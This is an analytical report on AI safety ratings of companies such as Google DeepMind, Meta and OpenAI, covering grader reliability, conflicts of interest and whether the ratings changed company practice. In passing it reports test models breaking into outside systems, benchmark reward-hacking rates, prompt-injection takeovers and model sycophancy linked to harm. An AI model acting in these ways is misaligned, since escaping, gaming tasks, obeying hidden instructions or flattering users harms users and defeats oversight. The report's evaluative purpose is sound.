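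Confidentiality may help reviewers to be frank about powerful companies, but FLI could publish the spread of grades in each domain without naming anyone. Suppose four reviewers grade each domain, and a typical reviewer's grade is 0.7 points (two letter steps) from the average. If reviewers' differences are independent from one domain to the next, the choice of panel would typically shift a company's overall score by about 0.14 points, and the gap between two companies by about 0.2. Google DeepMind's 0.69-point lead over Meta is much larger than that, but a different panel might reverse OpenAI's 0.27-point lead over Google DeepMind.

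These assumptions may be too pessimistic, since the scores have been quite stable. Between December 2025 and July 2026, the scores of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind changed by no more than 0.07 points, even though the panel lost two members and gained one. However, the six reviewers who stayed may have remembered their earlier grades. Stable scores also don't prove that the panel is right, because the reviewers could have repeated their earlier mistakes.

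Stelling and colleagues are much more open about their judgements, giving over 100,000 words of reasons and suggestions on over 100 pages of frameworks. They admit that reasonable people might choose different marks, especially where a company's language is ambiguous. But they don't report how often the scorers and reviewers disagreed before they revised the marks.

SaferAI twice lowered its mark for Meta's policy on pausing, although Meta doesn't seem to have changed the policy, so individual marks can be quite unreliable. The overall scores are steadier because errors on the 65 criteria partly cancel out, and Meta's overall score fell by only one point.

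Wang and colleagues are the only raters with a published agreement figure for all four companies. Their two scorers agreed on 76% of the yes-or-no questions about the White House commitments. If each scorer had said yes at random half the time, they would have agreed on about 50% of the questions. Against that baseline, they achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. Graders choosing among seven marks or thirteen letter grades would probably agree exactly even less often, though many of their disagreements would be small.

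Alaga and colleagues anticipated this problem. They also warned that because grading frameworks requires judgement, few people might be able to do it credibly. A Delphi study like the one they proposed would provide the missing statistic if the organisers published the grades given before and after the graders' discussion.

### Whose standard is it?

How bad a score of 20% is depends on what the rater counts as 100%. Stelling and colleagues call their criteria an "aspirational benchmark" and accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They chose this benchmark because regulators and investors may expect AI companies to provide as much assurance as companies in other dangerous industries do.

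The raters' choice of criteria has some support beyond their own preferences. Many of the criteria include practices that had broad support among experts in a 2023 study by Jonas Schuett and colleagues. Some also resemble provisions of the European Union's Code of Practice. The criteria on probabilities and unknown risks are more open to dispute, because no AI company has yet shown how to meet them well.

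The Index has a different weakness. It briefly describes each letter grade, but reviewers decide for themselves what counts as comprehensive testing or a credible plan. A reviewer who thinks nobody should build superintelligence at present might reasonably fail every company's plan, while one who thinks gradual improvement is enough might give Google DeepMind a B for the same evidence. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, blames the low grades on weak regulation. He told NBC News that there are fewer regulations on AI than on making sandwiches, according to The American Bazaar. Weak regulation may explain the low grades, but a more lenient panel would also have given better ones.

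This objection matters more for the absolute grades than for comparisons, because a rater who applies a demanding standard to every company can still identify which one has the better whistleblowing policy. A score of 20% doesn't mean that a company has done a fifth of what is needed to be safe.

Google DeepMind has said little in public about the standards. It responded to the December 2025 Index by saying it would "continue to innovate on safety and governance at pace with capabilities". The Index does not grade Microsoft or Amazon.

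Mistral complained, according to NDTV, that the Index doesn't suit its open models. This is somewhat justified for a few indicators, such as protecting safeguards from further training. A reader who thinks the benefits of open models outweigh their risks could fairly object to the marks lost on them.

But most of the indicators apply equally well to open models. Mistral could publish the safety framework it promised at Seoul, or a whistleblowing policy, without changing how it releases models. The Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud also release open models, and both got a better grade than Meta for Current Harms. So Mistral's objection explains only a small part of why it came last. The objection would also have applied to Meta when it was releasing the weights of its best models, but it is less relevant to Muse Spark.

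### Which harms should count?

One of the Future of Life Institute's own reviewers called the Current Harms domain "not a fully representative assessment of current harm". The institute agrees that the domain probably understates the harm. It lists several effects that the benchmarks miss, including psychosis associated with AI, people's declining ability to think for themselves, concentration of power, and damage to education and the environment. Many of these are hard to measure or to attribute to one company.

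FLI recommends treating benchmark results as a minimum standard. Reviewers described passing the benchmarks as "basic functionality". One reviewer argued that some of the largest harms so far, such as suicides, may occur because a model is too eager to please its user. A test of whether the model follows instructions could miss this eagerness or even reward it.

FLI's new indicator on incidents helps, but it depends on which cases reach the courts and newspapers. Companies with hundreds of millions of users will tend to have more of these cases. A fairer comparison of Google and Meta would count serious harms relative to how much people use each company's AI, but nobody publishes the figures this requires. Current Harms may therefore be the domain whose grades least reflect what its name suggests.

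Others may object to Existential Safety, which makes up a sixth of the overall score. A reader who considers human extinction from AI far-fetched will see little reason to mark Meta down for lacking a plan to prevent it. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that leading governance frameworks don't explicitly address this domain, but includes it because prominent researchers, including Bengio, have called for companies to plan for extreme risks before they arise. A reader who shares that concern could object that the domain has too little weight, since it counts for no more than information sharing.

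This dispute has little effect on the overall grades of Google DeepMind and Meta. Assuming FLI rounds scores down to a letter, dropping Existential Safety and averaging the other five domains would raise Google DeepMind's score from 2.01 to about 2.2 and Meta's from 1.32 to about 1.5. Google DeepMind would still get a C and Meta a D+.

### Do the grades predict what happens?

If the grades measured safety well, companies with better grades should have fewer serious failures, other things being equal. A first rough test came in the summer of 2026. After FLI finished collecting evidence for the July edition, companies near the top of the Index, including Anthropic and OpenAI, disclosed that models being tested had entered outside computer systems. NPR reported that both companies have since said they are expanding their work with outside evaluators.

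The companies weren't equally exposed to this kind of failure, so these incidents don't show that the higher-graded companies are less safe. A model has to be very capable to break into a well-defended system, and the highest-graded companies have some of the most capable models. They may also run more hacking tests, which would give their models more chances to escape. A company that never tests whether its model can hack will have no such incidents during testing, and its users may be the first to find out what the model can do.

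Companies also differ in how hard they look for incidents and how willing they are to report them. A company with good monitoring will discover more failures than one that keeps poor records. Reporting them may affect its grade in two ways, because FLI has one indicator for a company's record of incidents and another for how openly it reports them. Disclosed incidents, or a lack of them, therefore wouldn't prove whether the grade given to Google DeepMind or Meta was accurate.

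A better test would compare the number of breaches with the amount of testing, under rules that required every company to report. Even then, with only nine companies in the Index, it would take several years to separate a real pattern from luck. The incidents do support the panel's conclusion that even the leading companies are far from adequate, more strongly than they support any particular ranking.

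Tests of how models behave don't rely on companies' voluntary disclosures. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched a tracker with 17 benchmarks. Two of its results, reported in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, show how difficult it is to compare test results with a company's grade.

| Test | Google | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking: how often a model exploits loopholes to score well without really completing the task | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 0.8% (OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra), 4.1% (Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5), 50.9% (xAI's Grok 4.7) |
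| Prompt injection: how often attackers take over a model by hiding instructions in what it reads, within 15 attempts | 2.3% (Gemini 4 Argon) | 94.3% (Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL) |

On reward hacking, models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places, which matches the companies' position in the Index. But Gemini 3.8 Flash did worse than Grok 4.7, although Google DeepMind has a C and xAI an F. On prompt injection, two of Google's models did better than any others. Google's results come from different models and suggest that a single grade for Google DeepMind can hide large differences between them. Someone choosing one of these models would learn more from tests of that model.

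## How independent are the raters?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) takes no money from the companies in its Index, but it campaigns for laws that would restrict them. SaferAI helped to write the safety framework of G42, which came third in its ratings. A rater might favour a company it has worked with, and one with firm views on AI policy might grade every company harshly or give extra credit to companies that agree with it.

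### FLI's money

FLI refuses donations from large technology companies and from any company trying to build artificial general intelligence, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Finances*. It also refuses government money. Elon Musk funded its first grant programme shortly after its founding in 2014, but it no longer accepts money from his AI company, xAI. FLI gave xAI an F in July 2026, so Musk's early support doesn't seem to have helped the company's grade.

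FLI's largest donor by far is Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum. His 2021 gift was worth $665.8 million, according to *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*, a profile on InfluenceWatch, a website about advocacy groups. FLI calls the gift unconditional and says Buterin has no role in its decisions.

One donor supplied 99% of the Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) income in 2025, according to its independently audited *Financial Statements*. That donor must be the Lightcone Foundation, which gave $45.2 million of the $45.4 million total. FLI's executive director sits on Lightcone's board. FLI says it did only limited fundraising that year and used an endowment to cover spending beyond its income. Part of Buterin's gift serves as an endowment, so Lightcone's grant may have come from that money, but FLI doesn't say. If it did, FLI has little need to please any current donor.

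Jaan Tallinn is the only donor with a formal say in the positions of the Future of Life Institute (FLI). He is one of its five directors, who are all subject to the same conflict-of-interest policy. FLI does not state in its account of its finances whether any director owns shares in an AI company. Directors don't assign the grades, but such holdings would still be worth disclosing, since a director could benefit from a company's success even though FLI takes no money from it.

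### FLI's campaigns

FLI is not neutral about AI policy. In early 2023 it published an open letter calling for a six-month pause on advanced AI research, according to The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. It also organised the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), and lists the statement among its own open letters. Companies can get credit in the Index for endorsing that statement.

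Campaigning is a large part of FLI's work. In 2025 it spent $5.8 million on media and outreach, more than the $5.0 million it spent on its staff.

Two people closely involved in the Index have used its results to argue for regulation. Max Tegmark, who chairs FLI, told Krishan that the race between companies can end well only with "binding safety standards on everyone". Sabina Nong, who led the evidence-gathering, said that corporate self-governance is "just in itself inadequate". She also said that Google DeepMind and Meta had "voided" their promises to pause "entirely". The reviewers' published comments about Meta are milder.

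Nong may have formed her opinion from the evidence she gathered. She gives no grades, but her opinion matters because reviewers depend on her team to select and summarise that evidence. FLI also has an interest in low grades, because they support its argument that companies can't regulate themselves. That interest is more reason to question how low the grades are than to question how the companies rank.

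### The review panel

The table summarises the seven reviewers' posts and some of their other roles, mostly from the biographies that Future of Life Institute published.

| Reviewer | Main post | Other roles and public positions |
|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell | Professor of computer science, Berkeley | Signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk and the 2025 statement on superintelligence |
| David Krueger | Assistant professor, University of Montreal | Initiated the 2023 statement; was a founding research director at the UK AI Security Institute |
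| Sharon Li | Associate professor of computer science, Wisconsin-Madison | Signed the 2023 statement |
| Tegan Maharaj | Assistant professor, HEC Montréal | Leads a research group on ecological risk and responsible AI |
| Yi Zeng | Professor, Renmin University of China | Heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance |
| Robert Trager | Director, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Advises government and industry leaders |
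| Sneha Revanur | President of Encode | Founded Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation |

Five of the seven reviewers are professors who work on AI, one is a governance researcher, and one runs an advocacy group. None of the biographies describes someone who works for an AI company or who argues that extreme risks are exaggerated. FLI acknowledges that reviewers' backgrounds "inevitably shape their judgments".

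FLI says it chose reviewers who had no conflicts of interest, but it doesn't explain what would count as one. It doesn't say, for example, whether the industry leaders Trager advises work for any of the graded companies. FLI gave $26.7 million in grants to charitable organisations in 2025, more than half of its spending, but doesn't say whether a grant to a reviewer's organisation would count as a conflict.

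At least three reviewers have publicly supported statements about extreme risks. Russell said the 2025 statement is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures (The Daily Beast, *Godfathers of AI Warn Superintelligence Could Trigger Human Extinction*). The Center for AI Safety lists Li and Krueger as signatories of the 2023 statement, which warned that AI could cause human extinction.

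The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed the 2023 statement, so signing it doesn't make someone an opponent of the industry. Meta's leaders had not signed when the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* announced it. The grading sheets for Information Sharing record which companies' leaders signed, so Krueger, Li and Russell may have graded companies partly on whether their leaders had signed a statement that the three reviewers signed themselves. FLI doesn't disclose which reviewers graded that domain.

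### The two indicators that involve FLI

Two of the ten indicators in Information Sharing concern FLI's own activities: its survey and its superintelligence statement.

If reviewers weighted all ten indicators equally, these two would make up a fifth of the domain and a thirtieth of the overall score. A company that went from the equivalent of an F to an A on both would gain 0.8 points in the domain, about two letter steps. Its overall score would rise by only 0.13, but that could still change the grade of a company near a cutoff, such as Google DeepMind or Meta.

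Reviewers choose their own weights, so the real effect could range from zero to much more than this. If one of four reviewers based half of the domain grade on the two indicators, the same improvement would raise that reviewer's grade by 2.0 points, the domain average by 0.5 and the overall score by 0.08. Several reviewers would have to do this to change the overall score much.

The 2026 grades suggest that reviewers gave the two indicators little weight. The Chinese company Z.ai answered the survey and its chief executive signed the statement, while Alibaba Cloud did neither. If all indicators counted equally, Z.ai could have expected these two to put it about two letter steps ahead, but both companies got a D for Information Sharing. Alibaba Cloud could have made up the difference elsewhere in the domain, though it has no obvious advantage there and, unlike Z.ai, hadn't signed the Seoul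 commitments.

The indicators also explain little of Google DeepMind's lead over Meta in this domain. Both companies answered the survey in 2026, and neither company's leaders endorsed the statement. (Five Google DeepMind employees signed it, and nobody at Meta did.)

Giving credit for answering the survey is reasonable, since a company that answers is sharing information. The indicator for endorsing the statement is harder to defend. FLI argues that an endorsement publicly commits a company to restraint, but a company can be completely open about its models and still oppose a ban. FLI also organised the statement and doesn't say so in its entry for this indicator, although it calls the statement its own a few pages later.

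FLI's policy views probably affect the grades more through the grading scale. To earn an A for Information Sharing, a company must also advocate "stronger safety and accountability standards" in public and to legislators. The description of an F includes messaging that undermines safety regulation. Reviewers therefore see a list of the positions each company and its trade associations have taken on particular laws. The entries for Google and Meta both note that an association they belong to opposed an Illinois AI safety bill.

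Raters have a good argument for considering lobbying, because companies that lobby against safety laws can make everyone less safe. But people who care about safety can disagree about whether a particular bill is well written. A reader who thinks the Illinois bill was bad has reason to discount any marks that Google and Meta lost for opposing it.

### SaferAI and G42

Stelling and colleagues disclose twice that SaferAI "contributed to the process of writing" G42's framework, once where they list the companies they rated and once where they report the results. They don't say in either place which parts SaferAI worked on, whether G42 paid for the help, or whether the same people later scored the framework.

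G42 scored 24%, behind Anthropic (34%) and OpenAI (33%) but ahead of Meta, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon. It ranked that high because of its 38% for risk governance, second only to Anthropic's score. On the other three dimensions alone, it would have come fifth, averaging about 20% against about 23% each for Meta and Google DeepMind.

SaferAI could have produced this result without favouritism. It knows what its criteria reward, so a company that takes its advice should score well. G42's framework might really be better, or it might only match SaferAI's criteria more closely. SaferAI's scorers may also have given G42's wording credit more readily because colleagues had helped to write it. The Index doesn't cover G42, so it can't be used to check SaferAI's rating.

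The tie has little effect on the scores of the other four companies. Removing G42 would move each up one place without changing its percentage, and the median would stay at 18%. Only the peer ceiling might fall, because G42 has some of the best governance marks.

The more general problem is that a company could seek a rater's help to get a better rating. SaferAI gives every company free suggestions on each criterion, which is a fairer way to help because they can all use the same advice.

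### AI Lab Watch and other contributors

Zach Stein-Perlman ran AI Lab Watch by himself, so readers know whose views shaped its scores. He also ran a companion site about companies' safety claims.

Some of the groups that supply evidence for the Index also have causes of their own. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports people in the industry who want to report risks, helped FLI research the quality of companies' whistleblowing policies. The Center for AI Safety, which provides one of the four sets of benchmarks in Current Harms, later led the public statement against Anthropic. This doesn't seem to have hurt Anthropic's results, since its model did much better than Google's on those benchmarks.

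### Could anyone more neutral do it?

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, is the public body that comes closest to doing similar work. In September 2025 it published a report comparing how AI companies manage risks, which the Future of Life Institute describes as one of the first of its kind. But the OECD based the report on what companies had volunteered through the G7's reporting scheme, and Meta has submitted nothing to that scheme.

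Experts whom the companies pay may not be a better choice. Google DeepMind, for example, pays its outside testers, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with it. FLI avoids this problem as an institution by refusing industry money. Almost anyone who knows enough to grade AI companies will also have an opinion about how governments should treat them.

Only FLI's reviewers give grades, and the grading sheets include an invitation to criticise FLI's methods. FLI published these sheets, with links to sources, and the companies' full survey answers. Readers can therefore check much of its work and, if they distrust the panel, use the same evidence to assign different grades. SaferAI goes further by publishing a quotation and a reason for each mark, so anyone can check whether it gave G42 more credit than other companies for similar wording.

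FLI asks companies about their ties to outside testers, and it could answer some of the remaining doubts by publishing the same information about its own reviewers and directors. It could also leave the two indicators that involve FLI out of the grade and report them separately. SaferAI could ask someone outside the organisation to score G42.

FLI says it wants reviewers with more varied expertise and from more parts of the world. That would help, but a reviewer from another country may still share FLI's views on regulation. Adding someone who opposes FLI's campaigns would better test whether the grades depend on those views. If that person also gave Google DeepMind a C and Meta a D+, the grades would be much harder to dismiss as advocacy.

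## Have the ratings changed what companies do?

More companies answer the Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) survey than when the Index began, and Meta has followed some of FLI's advice. It is much harder to show that a rating has made any company more careful, because new laws or promises companies had already made could also explain the biggest improvements since 2024. Several companies also weakened important commitments while being graded.

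### How ratings are supposed to work

The Future of Life Institute says in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* that it grades companies because competition can start a race to the bottom in which they put profit ahead of safety. It hopes that regular public reviews will improve the companies' incentives.

A bad grade carries no direct penalty, so it can influence a company only through people whose opinion matters to the company. Stelling and colleagues argue that companies often respond to public evaluation, especially when their reputation affects recruitment or their relations with regulators. A researcher with several job offers might turn down a company with an F. Investors could use ratings to judge their exposure to AI risks, and businesses that build products on a model could use them to see what liabilities they might take on. Campaigners could cite the results in calling for new laws.

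Ratings could also help without outside pressure, by giving a company's safety team a list of gaps to show its managers. SaferAI's list is more detailed than FLI's, with a suggestion for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion. FLI gave each company three or four recommendations in 2026.

Stelling and colleagues cite four works for their claim about reputation, but these give it little support. Two are about recruitment: a 1997 article by Daniel Turban and Daniel Greening on corporate social performance and prospective employees, and a 2008 article by C. B. Bhattacharya and colleagues on using social responsibility to attract talent. A third, by Judith van Erp, is about naming and shaming corporate offenders. The fourth, presumably cited by mistake, is a study of sexual activity and contraceptive use among Nigerian schoolchildren.

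Job seekers may prefer responsible companies, but for ratings to work through recruitment, a company also has to notice that it is losing staff because of its grade and then change what it does. Naming an offender differs from grading a company, because the offender has broken a rule, while most of what the raters grade is voluntary.

A company could also respond by raising its score without improving its safety practices. Stelling and colleagues suggest that future research compare companies' written commitments with model reports, case studies and interviews, which would help show how often this happens.

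### Investors, customers and lawmakers

When Stelling and colleagues argue for ratings, they give no example of an investor, customer or regulator who acted on a score. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) refers to "policymakers, researchers, and practitioners who rely on the Index" but doesn't name any there. The influence of legislation on the ratings is easier to document. For the 2026 edition, FLI added provisions from California, New York and Illinois laws to its grading sheets as background for reviewers.

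Lawmakers can also put pressure on a company without a rating. In August 2025, British lawmakers wrote to Google DeepMind about its late safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, calling the delay a "failure to honour" its Seoul commitment, Fortune reported. They also objected that the company wouldn't confirm whether government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute had helped test the model. Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments. The Index would have been little help to these lawmakers, since FLI's panel had given the company a B for Information Sharing in July.

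### Who answers the survey

The survey provides the best record of how companies have responded to the Index itself.

| Edition | Companies that answered | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2 of 6: xAI, Z.ai | Only pointed to public documents | Only pointed to public documents |
| July 2025 | 3 of 7: OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai | No | No |
| December 2025 | 5 of 8: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai | Yes | No |
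| July 2026 | 5 of 9: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, Z.ai | Yes | Yes |

The first row comes from the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), which also records that OpenAI declined to support the project. The institute's *Indicator FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025) lists the three companies that answered in July 2025.

Max Tegmark, FLI's president, told Axios in July 2026 that companies had shown little or no interest at first and that their later answers show they "care". Interest has grown, although two companies answered from the start and the number answering has not risen since December 2025. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, FLI's press release for the December edition, called it "a win for transparency" that five companies had taken part "for the first time", though only Anthropic and Google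 DeepMind were new that month.

The survey has also become easier to answer. The first version had 85 questions in seven categories, including cybersecurity. By December 2025, it had 34 questions and no separate section on cybersecurity, the subject on which outsiders most need companies' help.

Companies have a small incentive to answer FLI's survey, whatever they think of the Index. In the first edition, FLI lowered a company's transparency grade by one step for not engaging with the survey, which would reduce its overall score by 0.05 to 0.07 points. Answering is now one of ten indicators in Information Sharing, and would add about 0.07 points to the overall score if reviewers weighted the ten equally. Meta finished only 0.02 points above the cutoff for a D+ in 2026, so it might have received a lower grade if it had not answered.

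Answering the surveys doesn't guarantee that a company will keep its safety commitments. Z.ai is the only company to have answered all four, yet it has never published the safety framework it promised at Seoul. In December 2025, FLI reported that Z.ai was developing a plan for existential risk. Seven months later, FLI described the company's approach of deferring to government guidance as "complete passivity".

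### Do companies follow the advice?

Tegmark also told Axios that the survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions". He may well have heard this from people at the companies, but he has an interest in the Index's success, and no company confirms it in the article.

Public replies from the companies don't show whether the ratings changed what the companies do. Kachwala (2025) reported three replies for Reuters in *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows*, after the December 2025 edition of the Index. Google DeepMind promised to keep innovating on safety, and OpenAI said it shares its research to help raise industry standards. xAI sent what looked like an automatic reply, "Legacy media lies". Meta didn't respond, and none of the three replies mentioned changing anything because of the Index.

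A better test is to compare the recommendations in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) with the next edition's findings on what the companies did, as in the table.

| Advice, December 2025 | Situation in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta: answer the survey | Done |
| Meta: test models more broadly and rigorously | Reviewers credited it with more internal and external tests |
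| Meta: set up oversight bodies with real power | Reviewers found that the board has no power over deployment |
| Meta: make whistleblower protections transparent | Policy still unpublished |
| Google DeepMind: define measurable thresholds | FLI repeated the advice |
| Google DeepMind: clarify who acts when a model crosses a threshold | FLI repeated the advice |
| Google DeepMind: stop choosing and paying its own outside testers | Still pays them |
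| Google DeepMind: lobby less against state AI safety laws | FLI asked it to bring its policy positions into line with its safety commitments |

Meta followed more of the advice than Google DeepMind did. Google DeepMind could have set measurable thresholds or named a decision-maker when it rewrote its framework in April 2026, although six months is a short time for a large company to reorganise its oversight.

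OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy only after journalists revealed that it had restricted what departing staff could say, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025). The press seems to have mattered more than any grade in that case. The ratings may have had more influence on Anthropic, which had no public policy in July 2025, when FLI urged companies to publish theirs. By December Anthropic had promised to publish one, and by the next edition of the index it had done so.

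Even here, companies faced pressure from outside the Index. On 30 July 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) joined more than 30 organisations and experts in a separate campaign for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies (Future of Life Institute, *AI safety report cards are out. How did the major companies do?*, 2025). Google DeepMind and Meta faced the same campaign and received the same advice from FLI, but neither has published its policy.

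### What explains Meta's rise?

Meta's rise from an F to a D+ initially looks like a success for the Index. In December 2024, FLI's panel gave Meta 0.35 for Safety Frameworks because the company had no framework to assess. Meta published one on 3 February 2025, less than eight weeks later.

But Meta had already promised at Seoul to publish a framework before the Paris summit that month. That deadline is enough to explain the timing, though the Index may have added some pressure or affected what Meta wrote.

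Other companies' behaviour also favours the Seoul explanation. Seven of the twelve companies with a published framework, including Microsoft and Amazon, have never been in the Index, so they can't have published to improve their grades in it. xAI and Z.ai both scored 0.35 in December 2024, the same as Meta, and had made the same promise. xAI published a draft in February 2025, but Z.ai published nothing, so neither a promise nor a bad grade was enough on its own to guarantee a framework.

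New laws can't explain much about Meta's first framework, which came out less than a month after California's legislature received the bill that became SB 53, and before the EU published its Code of Practice in July 2025. The laws are a much better explanation for the fuller framework that Meta issued in April 2026. FLI writes that five companies published or updated frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. One of the five was xAI, which had stopped answering FLI's survey. This suggests that a company can update its framework without caring about its grade.

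By July 2025, Google DeepMind and Microsoft had signed the Code but Meta had not, and FLI was still urging Meta to sign in December. However, signing is one way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, and a company that refuses still has legal duties under the Act.

FLI's lists of progress don't reliably show what caused a change, or even when it happened. In December 2025, FLI praised Meta for publishing a framework that was ten months old and that FLI's panel had already graded in July.

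The Index is the most likely reason Meta answered the survey, which accounts for part of its rise in the ratings. No law required Meta to answer, and it hadn't promised to at Seoul. The more thorough testing of Muse Spark is harder to attribute to the Index. FLI had asked for it, but Meta also had a more capable model to test and new legal duties to prepare for.

### How to separate the causes

Records of companies' internal discussions would be the most direct evidence. An email in which a manager proposes a new policy because of a low grade would support Tegmark's claim, especially if the company had no legal reason to adopt the policy. Interviews with former employees could also help, though they may not know why executives made a decision.

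Without such records, researchers could look for changes that a rater recommends and no law requires, since changes that the law also requires are much weaker evidence of a rating's influence. If several companies adopted one of SaferAI's more unusual suggestions soon after it appeared, the rating would be a likely cause.

Researchers could also compare companies inside and outside the Index. If SaferAI's ratings showed Google DeepMind and Meta improving more than Microsoft and Amazon on the points FLI had criticised, that would be some evidence that FLI's grades influence companies. It would not be conclusive, because the sample is only four companies and FLI selects companies with the most capable models, which may face more pressure to improve anyway.

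A rater could get stronger evidence from an experiment in which it scores companies on new criteria, publishes a randomly chosen half of its suggestions, and holds back the rest for a year. If companies fixed more of the problems covered by the published suggestions than by the withheld ones, the suggestions were probably the reason. But companies would have to wait a year for some advice that might make them safer.

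### Weaker promises despite the grades

The strongest evidence against the ratings' influence is that companies have become less willing to promise a pause. FLI's panel found that by July 2026, after three earlier editions of the Index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided such promises.

SaferAI's ratings didn't prevent similar changes. Google DeepMind issued its vaguer framework about two months after SaferAI's July 2025 ratings. xAI published its final framework in August, and Stelling and colleagues found that the company had dropped its promise to let outside experts test its safeguards. xAI had also promised in its draft to notify law enforcement "immediately" in some situations, but in the final version it said only that it "may" do so.

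Disclosure hasn't steadily improved since grading began. Meta, Google and Amazon all scored lower in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) than in the 2024 edition, though tougher indicators may explain part of the drop.

Companies might have weakened their promises even further if nobody had been watching. SaferAI also made the changes easier to see by setting the old and new wording side by side. But publicity can only deter a company if the consequences matter to it, and the Index did little to penalize the retreat on pausing. Anthropic's grade for Safety Frameworks rose from a C+ to a B- in the same edition in which a reviewer said its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Of the other three companies that had retreated, Meta's grade rose, OpenAI's stayed the same and Google DeepMind's fell.

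The panel may have been right to raise those grades, because the new frameworks were more detailed in other ways. Still, a company could conclude from its grade that it can drop a burdensome promise and make up for it with better documentation. Lowering a company's framework grade by a full letter would have reduced its overall score by only 0.17 points, while a company that kept a promise to pause could lose its lead over competitors.
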